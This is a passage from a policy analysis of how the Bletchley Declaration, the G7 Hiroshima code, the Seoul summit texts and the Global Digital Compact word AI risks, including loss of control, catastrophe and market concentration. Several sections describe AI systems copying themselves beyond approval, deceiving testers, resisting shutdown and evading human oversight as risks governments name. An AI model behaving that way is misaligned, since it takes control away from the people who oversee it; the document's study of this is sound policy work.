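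CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary by Michael Frank, cites the finding that current systems "do not present an existential risk" but leaves out the sentence about future systems.

The UK also used the phrase "loss of control" when it reported back at home, although the signed declaration omits it and uses milder wording. A ministerial statement of 9 November, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists loss of control among the harms that attendees had recognised as "particularly pressing".

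The declaration does not mention market concentration in any form. The closest passages, on the digital divide and on helping developing countries build AI capacity, concern access to AI rather than control of it.

Concentration did come up at Bletchley. MPs asked Clifford which points in the communiqué or the roundtables had been hardest to agree on, and he named three unresolved questions:

- whether developers should release open-source models, which anyone can download and modify
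- how far "safety" should include harms such as bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects
- whether it is right that so few companies, all of them in the US, London or China, can build the most powerful models

The signatories addressed the scope of safety by listing fairness, privacy, bias and similar concerns and calling them all "critically important". They did not mention open-source models or market concentration.

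Open models and the concentration of economic power are connected subjects, which may be why the declaration mentions neither. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) explained that open models are easier to misuse but could stop a handful of companies from concentrating economic power. Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, chaired one of the roundtables. Governments had not settled the argument over open models, and a sentence against concentration would have helped the supporters of those models. It is a guess that this influenced the negotiators. Clifford said that open source had come up in the communiqué, but about concentration he said only that it had come up often at the summit, so it is unknown whether negotiators deleted a sentence on concentration or never had one.

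Others objected that the companies had too much influence over the event itself. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, complained of "complete industry capture" to Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*. Kak feared that if companies set the tone, new rules would entrench already dominant firms. In the chair's summaries, the worry about concentration appears in only one line, from the scientists' roundtable, about avoiding "the concentration of power we have seen with the internet".

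### Who asked for what

The UK chose the summit's subject and wrote the draft, so it was responsible for the strong wording, but it also had reasons to weaken it. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's benefits, and that frightening people too much would slow its adoption. The UK also wanted as many signatures as possible. In a later ChinaTalk interview, Matt Clifford said his team had always expected the part of the summit meant for the whole world to be "thin".

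The firmer promises were made in a separate agreement with fewer parties. On the second day, nine AI companies agreed with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia that governments would test the next generation of models for extreme risks before release. Cuéllar wrote that China had joined this commitment, but Clifford told MPs that the UK had always planned that session for "like-minded" countries, without China. Clifford is the better witness because he helped to organise the summit. Because the testing agreement was separate, the UK could accept a weaker declaration.

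According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission asked for a process for international collaboration on frontier safety. It also wanted the summit's approach to fit the EU's own AI legislation and to address cyberattacks and advanced systems escaping control. The signatories promised continued cooperation, but this was also one of the UK's objectives for the summit, so the promise is weak evidence of the Commission's influence. A passage allowing countries to classify risks under their "applicable legal frameworks" suits the EU better, because its AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The sentence before it recommends a "pro-innovation" approach, which was the UK government's own slogan. Since the Commission wanted attention to control, it probably did not write the softer sentence, though it may have accepted it.

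The United States pressed for a wider definition of safety. In a London speech on the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an elderly man off his health plan is not "existential for him" (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The next day she said that part of the American role had been "to require" an appreciation of the full spectrum of risks (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle*, 2023).

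The declaration's list of present-day harms fits that position, and Kak thought the summit's scope had widened late in the process. The speech came too late to affect the wording, which EU governments had finished approving two days earlier. American influence would have come through the contacts Clifford described with the White House and the Commerce Department, which were weekly and then daily. Emran Mian, a senior official who gave evidence alongside him, thought press reports had greatly exaggerated the split between present and future risks. It is unclear whether the list was already in the draft of 16 October.

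Washington seems to have had no objection to "catastrophic". A White House official's briefing note for Harris's speech uses the phrase "potentially catastrophic risks" (American Presidency Project, 2023). The evidence is mixed on whether Washington objected to language about loss of control. In the speech, Harris named cyberattacks and biological weapons as threats to humanity but did not mention systems that escape control. But Clifford found that President Biden's executive order of the same week covered misuse and issues of control in vocabulary very similar to the UK's.

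China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* includes a picture of him speaking at the summit. Clifford had gone to Beijing beforehand and found that he was "pushing on an open door". People there wanted to discuss risks very similar to those raised on Western AI safety forums, and a presentation at the Beijing Academy of AI covered systems that copy and improve themselves. Chinese experts were therefore familiar with the idea in the deleted sentence, but this does not show what Chinese diplomats wanted in the text.

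China's participation may be one reason the declaration's language is general. Clifford told MPs that "we obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level", just after mentioning the differences between China and the West. But he didn't connect this to any particular phrase, and a text for 28 governments would probably have been general even without China. He also thought the timing had helped secure China's agreement, because in late 2023 American export controls seemed to be working and China felt behind. He was not sure that it would have agreed even to a thin text six months later.

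Clifford refused to discuss the content of the negotiations or what individual delegations had contributed. Harris, Cuéllar and Martin do not say in their accounts who objected to the sentence about AI systems seeking influence, or to "dangerous". The UK could have made these edits itself, either to satisfy a delegation or to avoid an objection it expected. On this evidence, any claim that China or the United States removed the language is a guess.

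### The "state of the science" report

Along with the draft, the UK circulated a proposal for an annual report on the "state of the science" of AI safety. Academics from different countries would summarise existing research, and each country at the summit would nominate its own experts. Cuéllar said Carnegie had been arguing for an international expert panel. Clifford cautiously compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports inform climate negotiations. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had called for something similar.

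Ministers from all 28 countries, including China, agreed to the report on the second day of the summit. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. Clifford said that the UK had asked countries not to nominate people with large commercial interests. The plan was to finish in six months, before the South Korean summit, and he thought the timing was good because the companies were expected to release their next models soon afterwards. An MP asked whether a report that 28 people had to agree on would be out of date as soon as it appeared. Clifford answered that the UK had picked Bengio partly because he saw the urgency, and that UN processes traditionally take a long time.

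The declaration does not mention the report. Its signatories promise only to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Commissioning the report still helped governments that could not agree on how people might lose control of AI, because it let them pass the question to scientists. Bengio's group could use the words that governments had left out of the declaration, and its first full report has sections on loss of control and market concentration.

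## The G7 Hiroshima principles and code of conduct, 2023

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 leaders published eleven guiding principles for organizations that develop advanced AI and a longer code of conduct based on them. In the code, they asked developers to examine whether their models could copy themselves or help people build weapons of mass destruction or attack computer systems. They did not use the word "catastrophic", although all seven governments accepted it at Bletchley.

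### From a survey to a code

The process began in May 2023, when G7 leaders at the Hiroshima summit asked their ministers to set up talks on generative AI by the end of the year, with help from the OECD, a policy organization of mostly wealthy democracies. The leaders wrote that the talks "could include" governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use (quoted by Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, 2025). Ministers were therefore free to add other topics.

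Japan sent the members a questionnaire in June and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, an article by 上河辺 (2023) for a Japanese research institute, reports that all respondents named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk, and most named threats to privacy and intellectual property. Canada's privacy commissioner gave MPs the same top three risks, followed by bias, in testimony on openparliament.ca. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* contains the results and describes them as "a snapshot in time" from the first half of 2023.

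G7 digital ministers endorsed the OECD report on 7 September. In their statement, G7 (2023), they summarized its main concerns as transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety, "amongst others". They also proposed ten principles for developers. The first was to "take appropriate safety measures and consider societal risks" before releasing a system.

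Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023) describes the OECD report as an important input to the principles and the code. The report's influence is clear in the code's passages on disinformation, privacy and bias. But the ministers' summary of the report did not mention weapons, hacking or self-copying models, so the G7 may have taken these from another source.

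The code's list of risks has two plausible sources. The first is a voluntary code for AI companies that the EU and the United States planned to draft and put before G7 leaders. The EU's Margrethe Vestager announced that plan on 31 May, the day the G7 working group first met, as Inside Privacy reported in *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*. The second is the set of commitments that several companies made at the White House in July. Inflection AI wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the G7 code builds on commitments of that kind. Neither account shows who wrote the list.

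### The seven risks

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary. Under its first action, developers test their models at several points, especially before release, and "devote attention" to seven risks "as appropriate":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI could make easier to develop or obtain, including for groups that are not states
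- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- dangers to health and safety, including from AI systems that can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
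- a chain reaction in which one event does considerable damage to as much as a whole city, field of activity or community

The G7 qualified the item on hacking by noting that the same capabilities can be useful for defence and that a developer might reasonably include them. It did not similarly qualify the items on weapons or self-copying.

### Is self-replication loss of control?

The G7's wording on self-replication does not distinguish copying that people have approved from copying that they have not. It therefore covers a company telling a model to start fifty copies of itself for a busy afternoon, even though the company can shut them down in the evening and has not lost control. It also covers the ordinary practice of using a large model to train a smaller one. Five months later, the scientists at the Beijing dialogue made the distinction in their red line on self-copying.

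If a model copies itself, unprompted, to servers that its developer cannot reach, the developer does not control the copies. If there are enough of them, nobody can readily find and delete them all. This would be loss of control in the full sense, even if the copies did nothing harmful.

The 2026 Safety Report lists three conditions for active loss of control: capability, deployment and a tendency to cause harm. The G7 code covers the first two, with an item on self-replication, which is a capability, and one on critical infrastructure, which is mostly about deployment. It leaves out the third. The G7 did not ask developers to look for models that pursue unintended goals, deceive their testers or resist being shut down, and the terms "alignment" and "human oversight" do not appear in the code.

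Under the G7 code, developers should share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". The phrase refers to people, because the G7 ministers used "AI actors" in their September statement for the developers, deployers and users of AI. It is therefore not an exception, although it could easily be taken to mean AI systems evading their controls.

The code therefore includes one way in which people could lose control but does not mention the loss itself. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "issues of control" but describes no behaviour that a developer could test for. The G7's item is more useful for testing, because an evaluator can give a model access to a spare server and see whether it copies itself there. However, a minister who read only the code might not learn why that test matters.

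### The drafts and the final texts

The public drafts cover only the principles, not the code. G7 members agreed a consultation draft on 9 October 2023, at a UN internet conference in Kyoto. The European Commission opened a survey on it on 13 October. The survey closed on 20 October, according to the law firm Covington, so the public had a week to comment. The G7 published the final texts on 30 October. The news outlet Table.Media hosts a rougher copy, the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023). It is undated but seems older than the consultation draft, because it contains leftover edits such as "this AI technology these technologies".

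| Subject | Ministers, 7 September | Draft principles | Final principles | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Offensive cyber capability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Self-copying models | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
| "Dangerous" capabilities | Absent | Named | Named | Named |
| What to guard against in training data | Not discussed | "Harmful model capabilities" | "Harmful biases" | "Harmful biases" |
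| Very large-scale harm | Absent | Absent | Absent | Up to "an entire city" |
| Market concentration | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The clearest deletion is the reference to training data that could give models harmful capabilities. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* called on developers to put safeguards on data "which could result in harmful model capabilities". A developer following this might leave detailed research on dangerous viruses out of a model's training data. The final version, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, asks developers to manage their data "to mitigate against harmful biases", and the heading no longer refers to "controls and audits". The final version also replaces "should commit" with the weaker "are encouraged".

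The final code still lists dangerous capabilities among the things to test for, but testing can only find them after a model has acquired them. Careful data selection might prevent a model from acquiring them, but the final texts don't include that safeguard. The change came after the consultation, so a company, a member government or somebody else could have asked for it.

The G7 also narrowed a passage on unacceptable systems. Under the consultation draft, developers should not build or deploy systems that "violate human rights" or "enable criminal misuse", among other things. The final principles and code both omit the first phrase, though they still refer to substantial risks to human rights. Both also rule out ways of developing or deploying AI, rather than the systems themselves. Only the code changed "enable" to "promote", which is narrower because few developers promote crime, while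 almost any capable model could enable it, for example by helping a criminal write a convincing letter.

The word "dangerous" survived in the G7 texts, though not at Bletchley. The G7 asks developers to share information on "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities", and the same phrase is in the code. Because the G7 members accepted the word in their own texts that week, they are less likely to have objected to it in general during the Bletchley talks, although one of them could still have disliked a particular sentence.

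### Catastrophe and concentration

None of these versions contains the word "catastrophic" or "existential". The nearest equivalent is the code's chain reaction, which fits the lower end of catastrophic risk, since most people would call the destruction of a city a catastrophe. But "up to" sets an upper limit, and a disaster that affected a continent or all of humanity would exceed it, unless "an entire domain activity" is taken to mean something like the whole of global finance. The weapons item has no such limit, but the G7 did not say how many people such a weapon might kill.

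No public draft contained the word, so this was an omission rather than a deletion. The G7 governments cannot have found the word unacceptable, given what they endorsed at Bletchley. A more likely explanation is that the text was meant to guide developers, who can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent but cannot test for catastrophe in general.

The code's purpose may also explain why it doesn't mention market concentration. Concentration is a feature of a market, so a company wouldn't find it by testing its own model. A code for AI companies is also an awkward place to raise concerns about too little competition among them. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and tech ministers discuss AI, data flows, digital infrastructure* shows that competition was on the agenda alongside AI when the ministers met in April 2023, but it was not among the topics that leaders suggested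 for the Hiroshima process.

Outside experts later raised both catastrophic risk and concentrated power over AI with the G7. In a brief for Italy's 2024 presidency, the Global Solutions Initiative (2024) proposed an international research organization as "a counterbalance to current oligopolistic trends". It cited a survey of 2,778 AI professionals in which about half put the chance that advanced AI would be catastrophic for humanity at 10% or more. A companion brief by Raj and Singh (2024) linked concentrated power over AI to inequality, weaker competition and a lack of democratic control. The G7 language they could cite was a promise to share the benefits of AI with partners beyond the G7, which does not address who controls the technology.

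### Are small groups more specific when they write to companies?

The code is more specific than most international texts on AI. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from Google, universities and US defence agencies, notes that, unlike many sets of AI principles, the code identifies who is responsible and what they should do. Under the code, developers should, for instance, store model weights in a secure environment with limited access, run a programme to detect insider threats, and publish a report on every significant new release.

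The code may be detailed because a small group of governments wrote it, or because they wrote it for companies. The G7's other texts help to separate these explanations, because the group was the same size each time. When the leaders described their own task on 30 October, they recognized "the need to manage risks" and to protect individuals, society and shared principles (G7, 2023), which is as general as anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Even within the code, companies receive instructions about staff training and access controls, while governments promise only to "develop proposals" for monitoring. The G7 was more precise about companies' duties than about its own, so a small membership was not enough to produce detail.

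The code of conduct lists seven risks and the principles do not, although the G7 published both on the same day and addressed both to companies. The best explanation is their difference in function, since the G7 intended the principles as a foundation and the code as practical guidance.

The detail also created few obligations, because the code is voluntary, developers consider the seven risks only "as appropriate", and each jurisdiction may apply the text in its own way. Some of the companies concerned were willing to accept it. Inflection welcomed the code on publication, and Christodorescu and Craven's group noted that Anthropic declared its support in November 2023. If the list resembled promises companies had already made in Washington, neither they nor the governments had much reason to resist it.

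The G7 named a specific risk, self-replication, that the Bletchley signatories did not, but its language was milder. The Bletchley signatories, a larger group of 28 governments that included China's, referred to catastrophe.

### The code after 2023

In December 2023, G7 ministers extended the eleven principles to everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, without changing their published wording. They also added a twelfth principle on responsible use, which covers digital literacy about risks such as disinformation, the top concern in Japan's survey.

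The following year, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies apply the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The resulting reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. Companies complete a questionnaire and publish their answers on the OECD's website. Seven Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, said at the launch that they would take part, according to *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

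The sixth of the framework's seven sections is on research and investment to "advance AI safety & mitigate social risks", and the seventh is on "advancing human and global interests". These headings are much broader than the code's items on weapons or self-copying. The code's seven risks are still relevant to companies' answers, because companies are reporting on how they apply the code. When Japan AISI presented the framework in August 2025, its slides on the background to the process still listed lack of transparency and disinformation first among the OECD report's main concerns.

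After G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Canada, in 2025, some of the follow-up work aimed to get more businesses to use AI. *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, from Canada's industry department, ISED, builds on the leaders' commitments there and on a July 2025 G7 workshop called "Advancing Trustworthy AI Adoption". It aligns its advice with the Hiroshima principles, which do not contain the list of seven risks. This is sensible for small businesses, which don't need to test whether their chatbots can copy themselves. But as G7 work turns from the few companies that build advanced models to the many that use them, officials have fewer occasions to repeat the part of the Hiroshima texts that comes closest to mentioning loss of control.

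## The Seoul summit texts, May 2024

The UK's draft for Bletchley warned that AI systems might seek influence and reduce human control, but the adopted declaration did not. Six months later, at the AI summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognized a similar possibility, that an AI model might be able, or inclined, to evade human oversight. The leaders of ten of those countries had issued their own declaration the day before, which mentions only a "broad range of risks".

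### Four documents and their endorsers

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders met online and adopted the nine-paragraph *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). Its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), is a plan for cooperation between the public institutes that test and study AI. Ministers met in person the next day and adopted a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

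The fourth document is a set of company promises that the two host governments announced on the first day. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories. Nine are American, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The others are Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates.

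| Document | Endorsers | China | Strongest wording on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and the EU | Not invited to the session | "broad range of risks" |
| Statement of Intent, 21 May | The same ten countries and the EU | Not invited to the session | "AI harms and safety incidents" |
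| Ministerial Statement, 22 May | The same ten countries and the EU, plus Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates | Attended but did not endorse | "evade human oversight" |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies, and four more by February 2025 | One Chinese company at first, later three | "deemed intolerable" |

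Companies also adopted a Seoul AI Business Pledge at a side event on 22 May. According to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024), the pledge covered safe and sustainable AI development and sharing AI's benefits. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Samsung joined both this pledge and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so the two are easy to confuse.

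China endorsed none of the three government texts, but it had a choice about only one. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, that China "refrained from signing" the Seoul Declaration. However, only participants in the leaders' session endorsed that text, and the hosts had not invited China to that session, as Nam (2024) reported the day before in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*.

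The ministers' statement is better evidence of what China was unwilling to sign. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions, and The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign. Neither source gives a reason for this. Matt Clifford doubted that China would have accepted even a thin text six months after Bletchley, which fits this outcome, but he was talking about the general political climate, not any sentence in the Seoul statement.

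### What leaders and ministers wrote about risk

The leaders recognized that companies at the frontier have a "particular responsibility", but they did not name any specific danger from advanced AI. The annex is more practical, though its signatories did not describe a severe risk either. They may share information about models, monitor harmful incidents and design tests together, and they hope to build an international network of institutes.

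The ministers used the word "severe" eight times and gave two examples of severe risks from frontier AI. One is a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying itself and adapting "without explicit human approval or permission".

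The G7 code lacks that last condition. The scientists at the Beijing dialogue had included much the same condition in their red line on self-copying two months before the Seoul summit. The ministers may have borrowed it, but anyone who thought carefully about self-copying would probably have added something similar.

"Propensity" is the more important word, because a model might be able to deceive its testers but have no tendency to do so. The G7 had asked developers to look only for abilities. The ministers also listed "deployment contexts" as a factor in assessing risk, so their statement covers all three of the 2026 Safety Report's conditions for active loss of control. Like the draft sentence at Bletchley, it describes AI systems working against human control, but the word "propensity" avoids attributing desires to software.

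The phrase "loss of control" is still missing, and so is the idea that control may be hard to regain. The ministers' description would fit a model that evades oversight for an hour before engineers easily switch it off. The word "catastrophic", which 28 countries had accepted at Bletchley, appears in neither the leaders' nor the ministers' text. The ministers used the milder word "severe" and did not say how much harm it implies. Their examples omit cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, though both are in the G7 code. The drafts that EU governments saw in May are not public, so it is unknown whether negotiators deleted any of these terms or the hosts never included them.

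None of the four documents mentions market concentration. In the closest passage, ministers promise to make AI resources easier to obtain for small companies, start-ups and universities.

That promise does have a strong verb. The ministers wrote "we are committed" or a close variant four times, twice about access to AI resources and once each about education and advancing the technology. In the paragraphs on severe risks they "recognize", "acknowledge", "note" and "plan". The ministers used their firmest verbs for innovation and inclusivity, although the nouns alone would suggest that safety had the strongest position in the statement.

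### Two hosts and a wider agenda

The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration without the passage on evading oversight. One day later, their ministers endorsed a text that included it. None of these governments can have found the stronger wording unacceptable, so its absence from the declaration does not show that the leaders objected to it.

The timetable is a better explanation. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a press release from the first day, shows that the hosts assigned innovation, inclusivity and the Bletchley commitments to the leaders, and safety, sustainability and resilience to the ministers. It is still unclear why the hosts divided the subjects that way. They may have thought that severe risks needed more technical discussion than an online meeting of leaders allowed, or they may have wanted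 a more cheerful text for the leaders to sign.

There is little public evidence of who wrote which passages. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session, and their technology ministers, Lee Jong-Ho and Michelle Donelan, co-chaired the ministers' session. The two leaders also published a joint newspaper article before the summit. Since each session had a Korean and a British chair, the division of subjects does not show that the UK drafted the passages on safety and South Korea the rest. The ministers thanked both countries for their work on the agenda without distinguishing between them.

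There is much better evidence that South Korea wanted the two extra words in the title. At a briefing the day before the summit, Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, said that Bletchley had focused on safety and that Seoul would add innovation and inclusivity to give a balanced view of AI's risks and benefits. Nam reports that Wang also expected the leaders' agreement to call all three essential. MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024) credits Yoon with proposing safety, innovation and inclusivity as the three values for AI.

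Yoon had been working on a similar agenda since 2022. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) connected the new agenda to South Korea's Digital Bill of Rights of September 2023, whose five principles are freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. The new agenda shares "safety" and "innovation" with that list, and its "inclusivity" is close to "solidarity". Yoon explained inclusivity as ensuring that people benefit from AI wherever they live and however much they earn. He named a wider digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes as dangers, but did not mention systems that escape control.

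National ambition was another motive. Daum News' *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week* quotes Park Sang-ook, Yoon's senior secretary for science, who hoped the summit would help South Korea become one of the world's three leading AI countries. A host with that aim has good reason to want a summit about more than AI's dangers. The UK had little reason to resist, since its government already called its approach to AI regulation "pro-innovation".

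Some critics thought the extra subjects weakened the summit. In CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson wrote that this criticism "has some merit", because a focus on safety had made Bletchley different from many other international meetings on AI. The criticism fits the leaders' declaration well but the ministers' statement less well, because six of the thirteen paragraphs in the statement's three main parts are on safety and are more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

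### The promise to define severe risk

The ministers also wanted to settle how much risk is too much. A threshold is a point fixed in advance, beyond which a developer must take extra precautions or stop. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. For AI, a threshold could be a probability of harm, a dangerous ability that testers can look for, or an amount of computing power used in training.

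The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds of severe risk and define the capabilities that could create it, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. They did not promise to decide on thresholds. The 27 governments could have kept their word without ever agreeing on one, because the proposals might never be developed and governments could reject any that were.

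The UK described the promise in firmer terms. Its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Donelan said countries would work together "to set thresholds where risks become severe". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* went further and reported that 27 nations and the EU would "set red lines".

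In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought that governments could use later summits to turn the thresholds into common standards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency developed its early nuclear safeguards. Belfield wrote that the states had agreed in Seoul to define thresholds and to agree on responses to them, but the ministers had not promised anything about responses.

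The governments do not appear to have published any joint proposal before the French summit in February 2025. In *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, was still asking countries to agree at the summit that international thresholds were needed. Transformer found no mention of thresholds in the leaked Paris draft and no plan to develop them later.

Technical work did continue. The OECD ran an expert survey and a public consultation, and during the Paris summit it held a discussion with the UK's AI Security Institute, where people from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI companies and officials. Some participants thought precise limits would be difficult because AI systems change quickly, have many uses and have caused few recorded accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The meeting left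 questions open, including what to do if a model crosses a threshold. Governments would have needed to answer that question before making a serious proposal.

Nobody was clearly responsible for getting further than this. The ministers did not name a country or organization to prepare the proposals, and the summits have no permanent staff. As Belfield points out, each host provides its own. The job therefore depended heavily on France, whose officials had told CSIS by the time of the Seoul summit that safety would be only one of five topics at their own summit. Sunak's government, which had promoted the promise most loudly, lost an election in July 2024. The weak verbs made it easy for the governments to let the plan lapse without quite breaking a commitment.

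### What the companies pledged

The companies made a firmer promise than the governments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each would also check how close its models were to those thresholds, explain how it would keep its models below them, and decide in advance what to do if it could not.

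For example, a company might set its threshold for unacceptable risk at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. It would test each new model for this ability. If a model came close, the company could train it to refuse such requests and protect it better against theft. If the risk was still above the threshold, the company's commitment would be "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

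Several conditions weaken the pledge. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". A company may change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may withhold commercially sensitive details from the public, though it should share them with trusted bodies such as its government. Ritchie and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, so for them the pledge mostly confirmed existing practice.

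The companies also did not specify which severe risks they meant, and their text does not mention biological weapons or evading human oversight. The ministers named both risks but promised only to work on proposals. The strongest verb and the clearest description of danger are in different documents with different signatories. A company could therefore keep its pledge with a framework that omitted the risk of models evading oversight. Accepting the ministers' account of that risk would not oblige a government to stop anyone.

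In their declaration, the leaders "note" the companies' commitments but "welcome" the annex on safety science. "Note" is neutral in UN practice, and the use of both words in one short text suggests that the drafters deliberately avoided endorsing the commitments. Although the UK and South Korea had obtained the commitments themselves, the leaders did not promise to check whether the companies kept them.

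There is a reasonable case for leaving the promise with companies, because they control the models and can stop a release immediately, while a new law might take years. The pledge also had a wider reach than the governments' texts, since the Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed it although China's government endorsed nothing in Seoul. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025. Ritchie and colleagues consider the commitments the summit's most significant result.

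But a company under pressure from competitors has a reason to set its threshold high or to revise it later, and only a government can make all companies stop at the same point. Bengio welcomed the pledge in the UK's press release and added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the signatory xAI, also saw the pledge as a foundation for national laws.

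The companies had promised their frameworks in time for the French summit, but its official programme excluded any follow-up from them, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organizations had to arrange the framework presentations themselves, at short notice, in hotels around Paris.

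## The Global Digital Compact, 2024

The terms "loss of control" and "catastrophic" did not appear in any public draft of the Global Digital Compact, so no government had to remove them. The zero draft of April 2024 did not mention market concentration either, but the next draft did, and that wording remained in the Compact the General Assembly adopted that September.

Governing AI is only one of the Compact's five objectives. The others are closing digital divides, widening access to the digital economy, protecting human rights online and governing data. The longest disputes had little to do with AI. The Compact is still the best of the six cases for studying how negotiators treat risk language, because the drafts show roughly when they added or removed each phrase.

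### The AI section from draft to draft

The United Nations published the zero draft, Rev.1 and Rev.2 during the talks, but *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, went only to governments at first. Outsiders learned its contents from a leak, according to Surasky's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024).

The text on AI changed little in later versions. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), a newsletter from Germany's internet registry, found that Rev.4 differed only slightly from Rev.3. The co-facilitators sent a last version, dated 6 September, to the President of the General Assembly. In *Latest on GDC*, a message to an internet governance mailing list, Alexander (2024) thought this version was largely unchanged. A US State Department official replied that only two paragraphs of Rev.4 had changed. Neither paragraph was about AI. On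 the subjects in the table below, the adopted text matches Rev.3.

| Subject | Zero draft, 1 April | Rev.1, 15 May | Rev.2, 26 June | Rev.3, 11 July, and adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective on AI | "Govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity" | "Strengthen international governance" of the same technologies "for the benefit of humanity" | "Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence and emerging technologies", same ending | "Enhance international governance of Artificial Intelligence", same ending |
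| "New risks for humanity" | In the AI section | In the opening | In the opening | In the opening |
| "Loss of control" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Human oversight | Absent | One mention | Three mentions | Three mentions |
| "Catastrophic" or "existential" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Early warning by the scientific panel | Included | Deleted | Absent | Absent |
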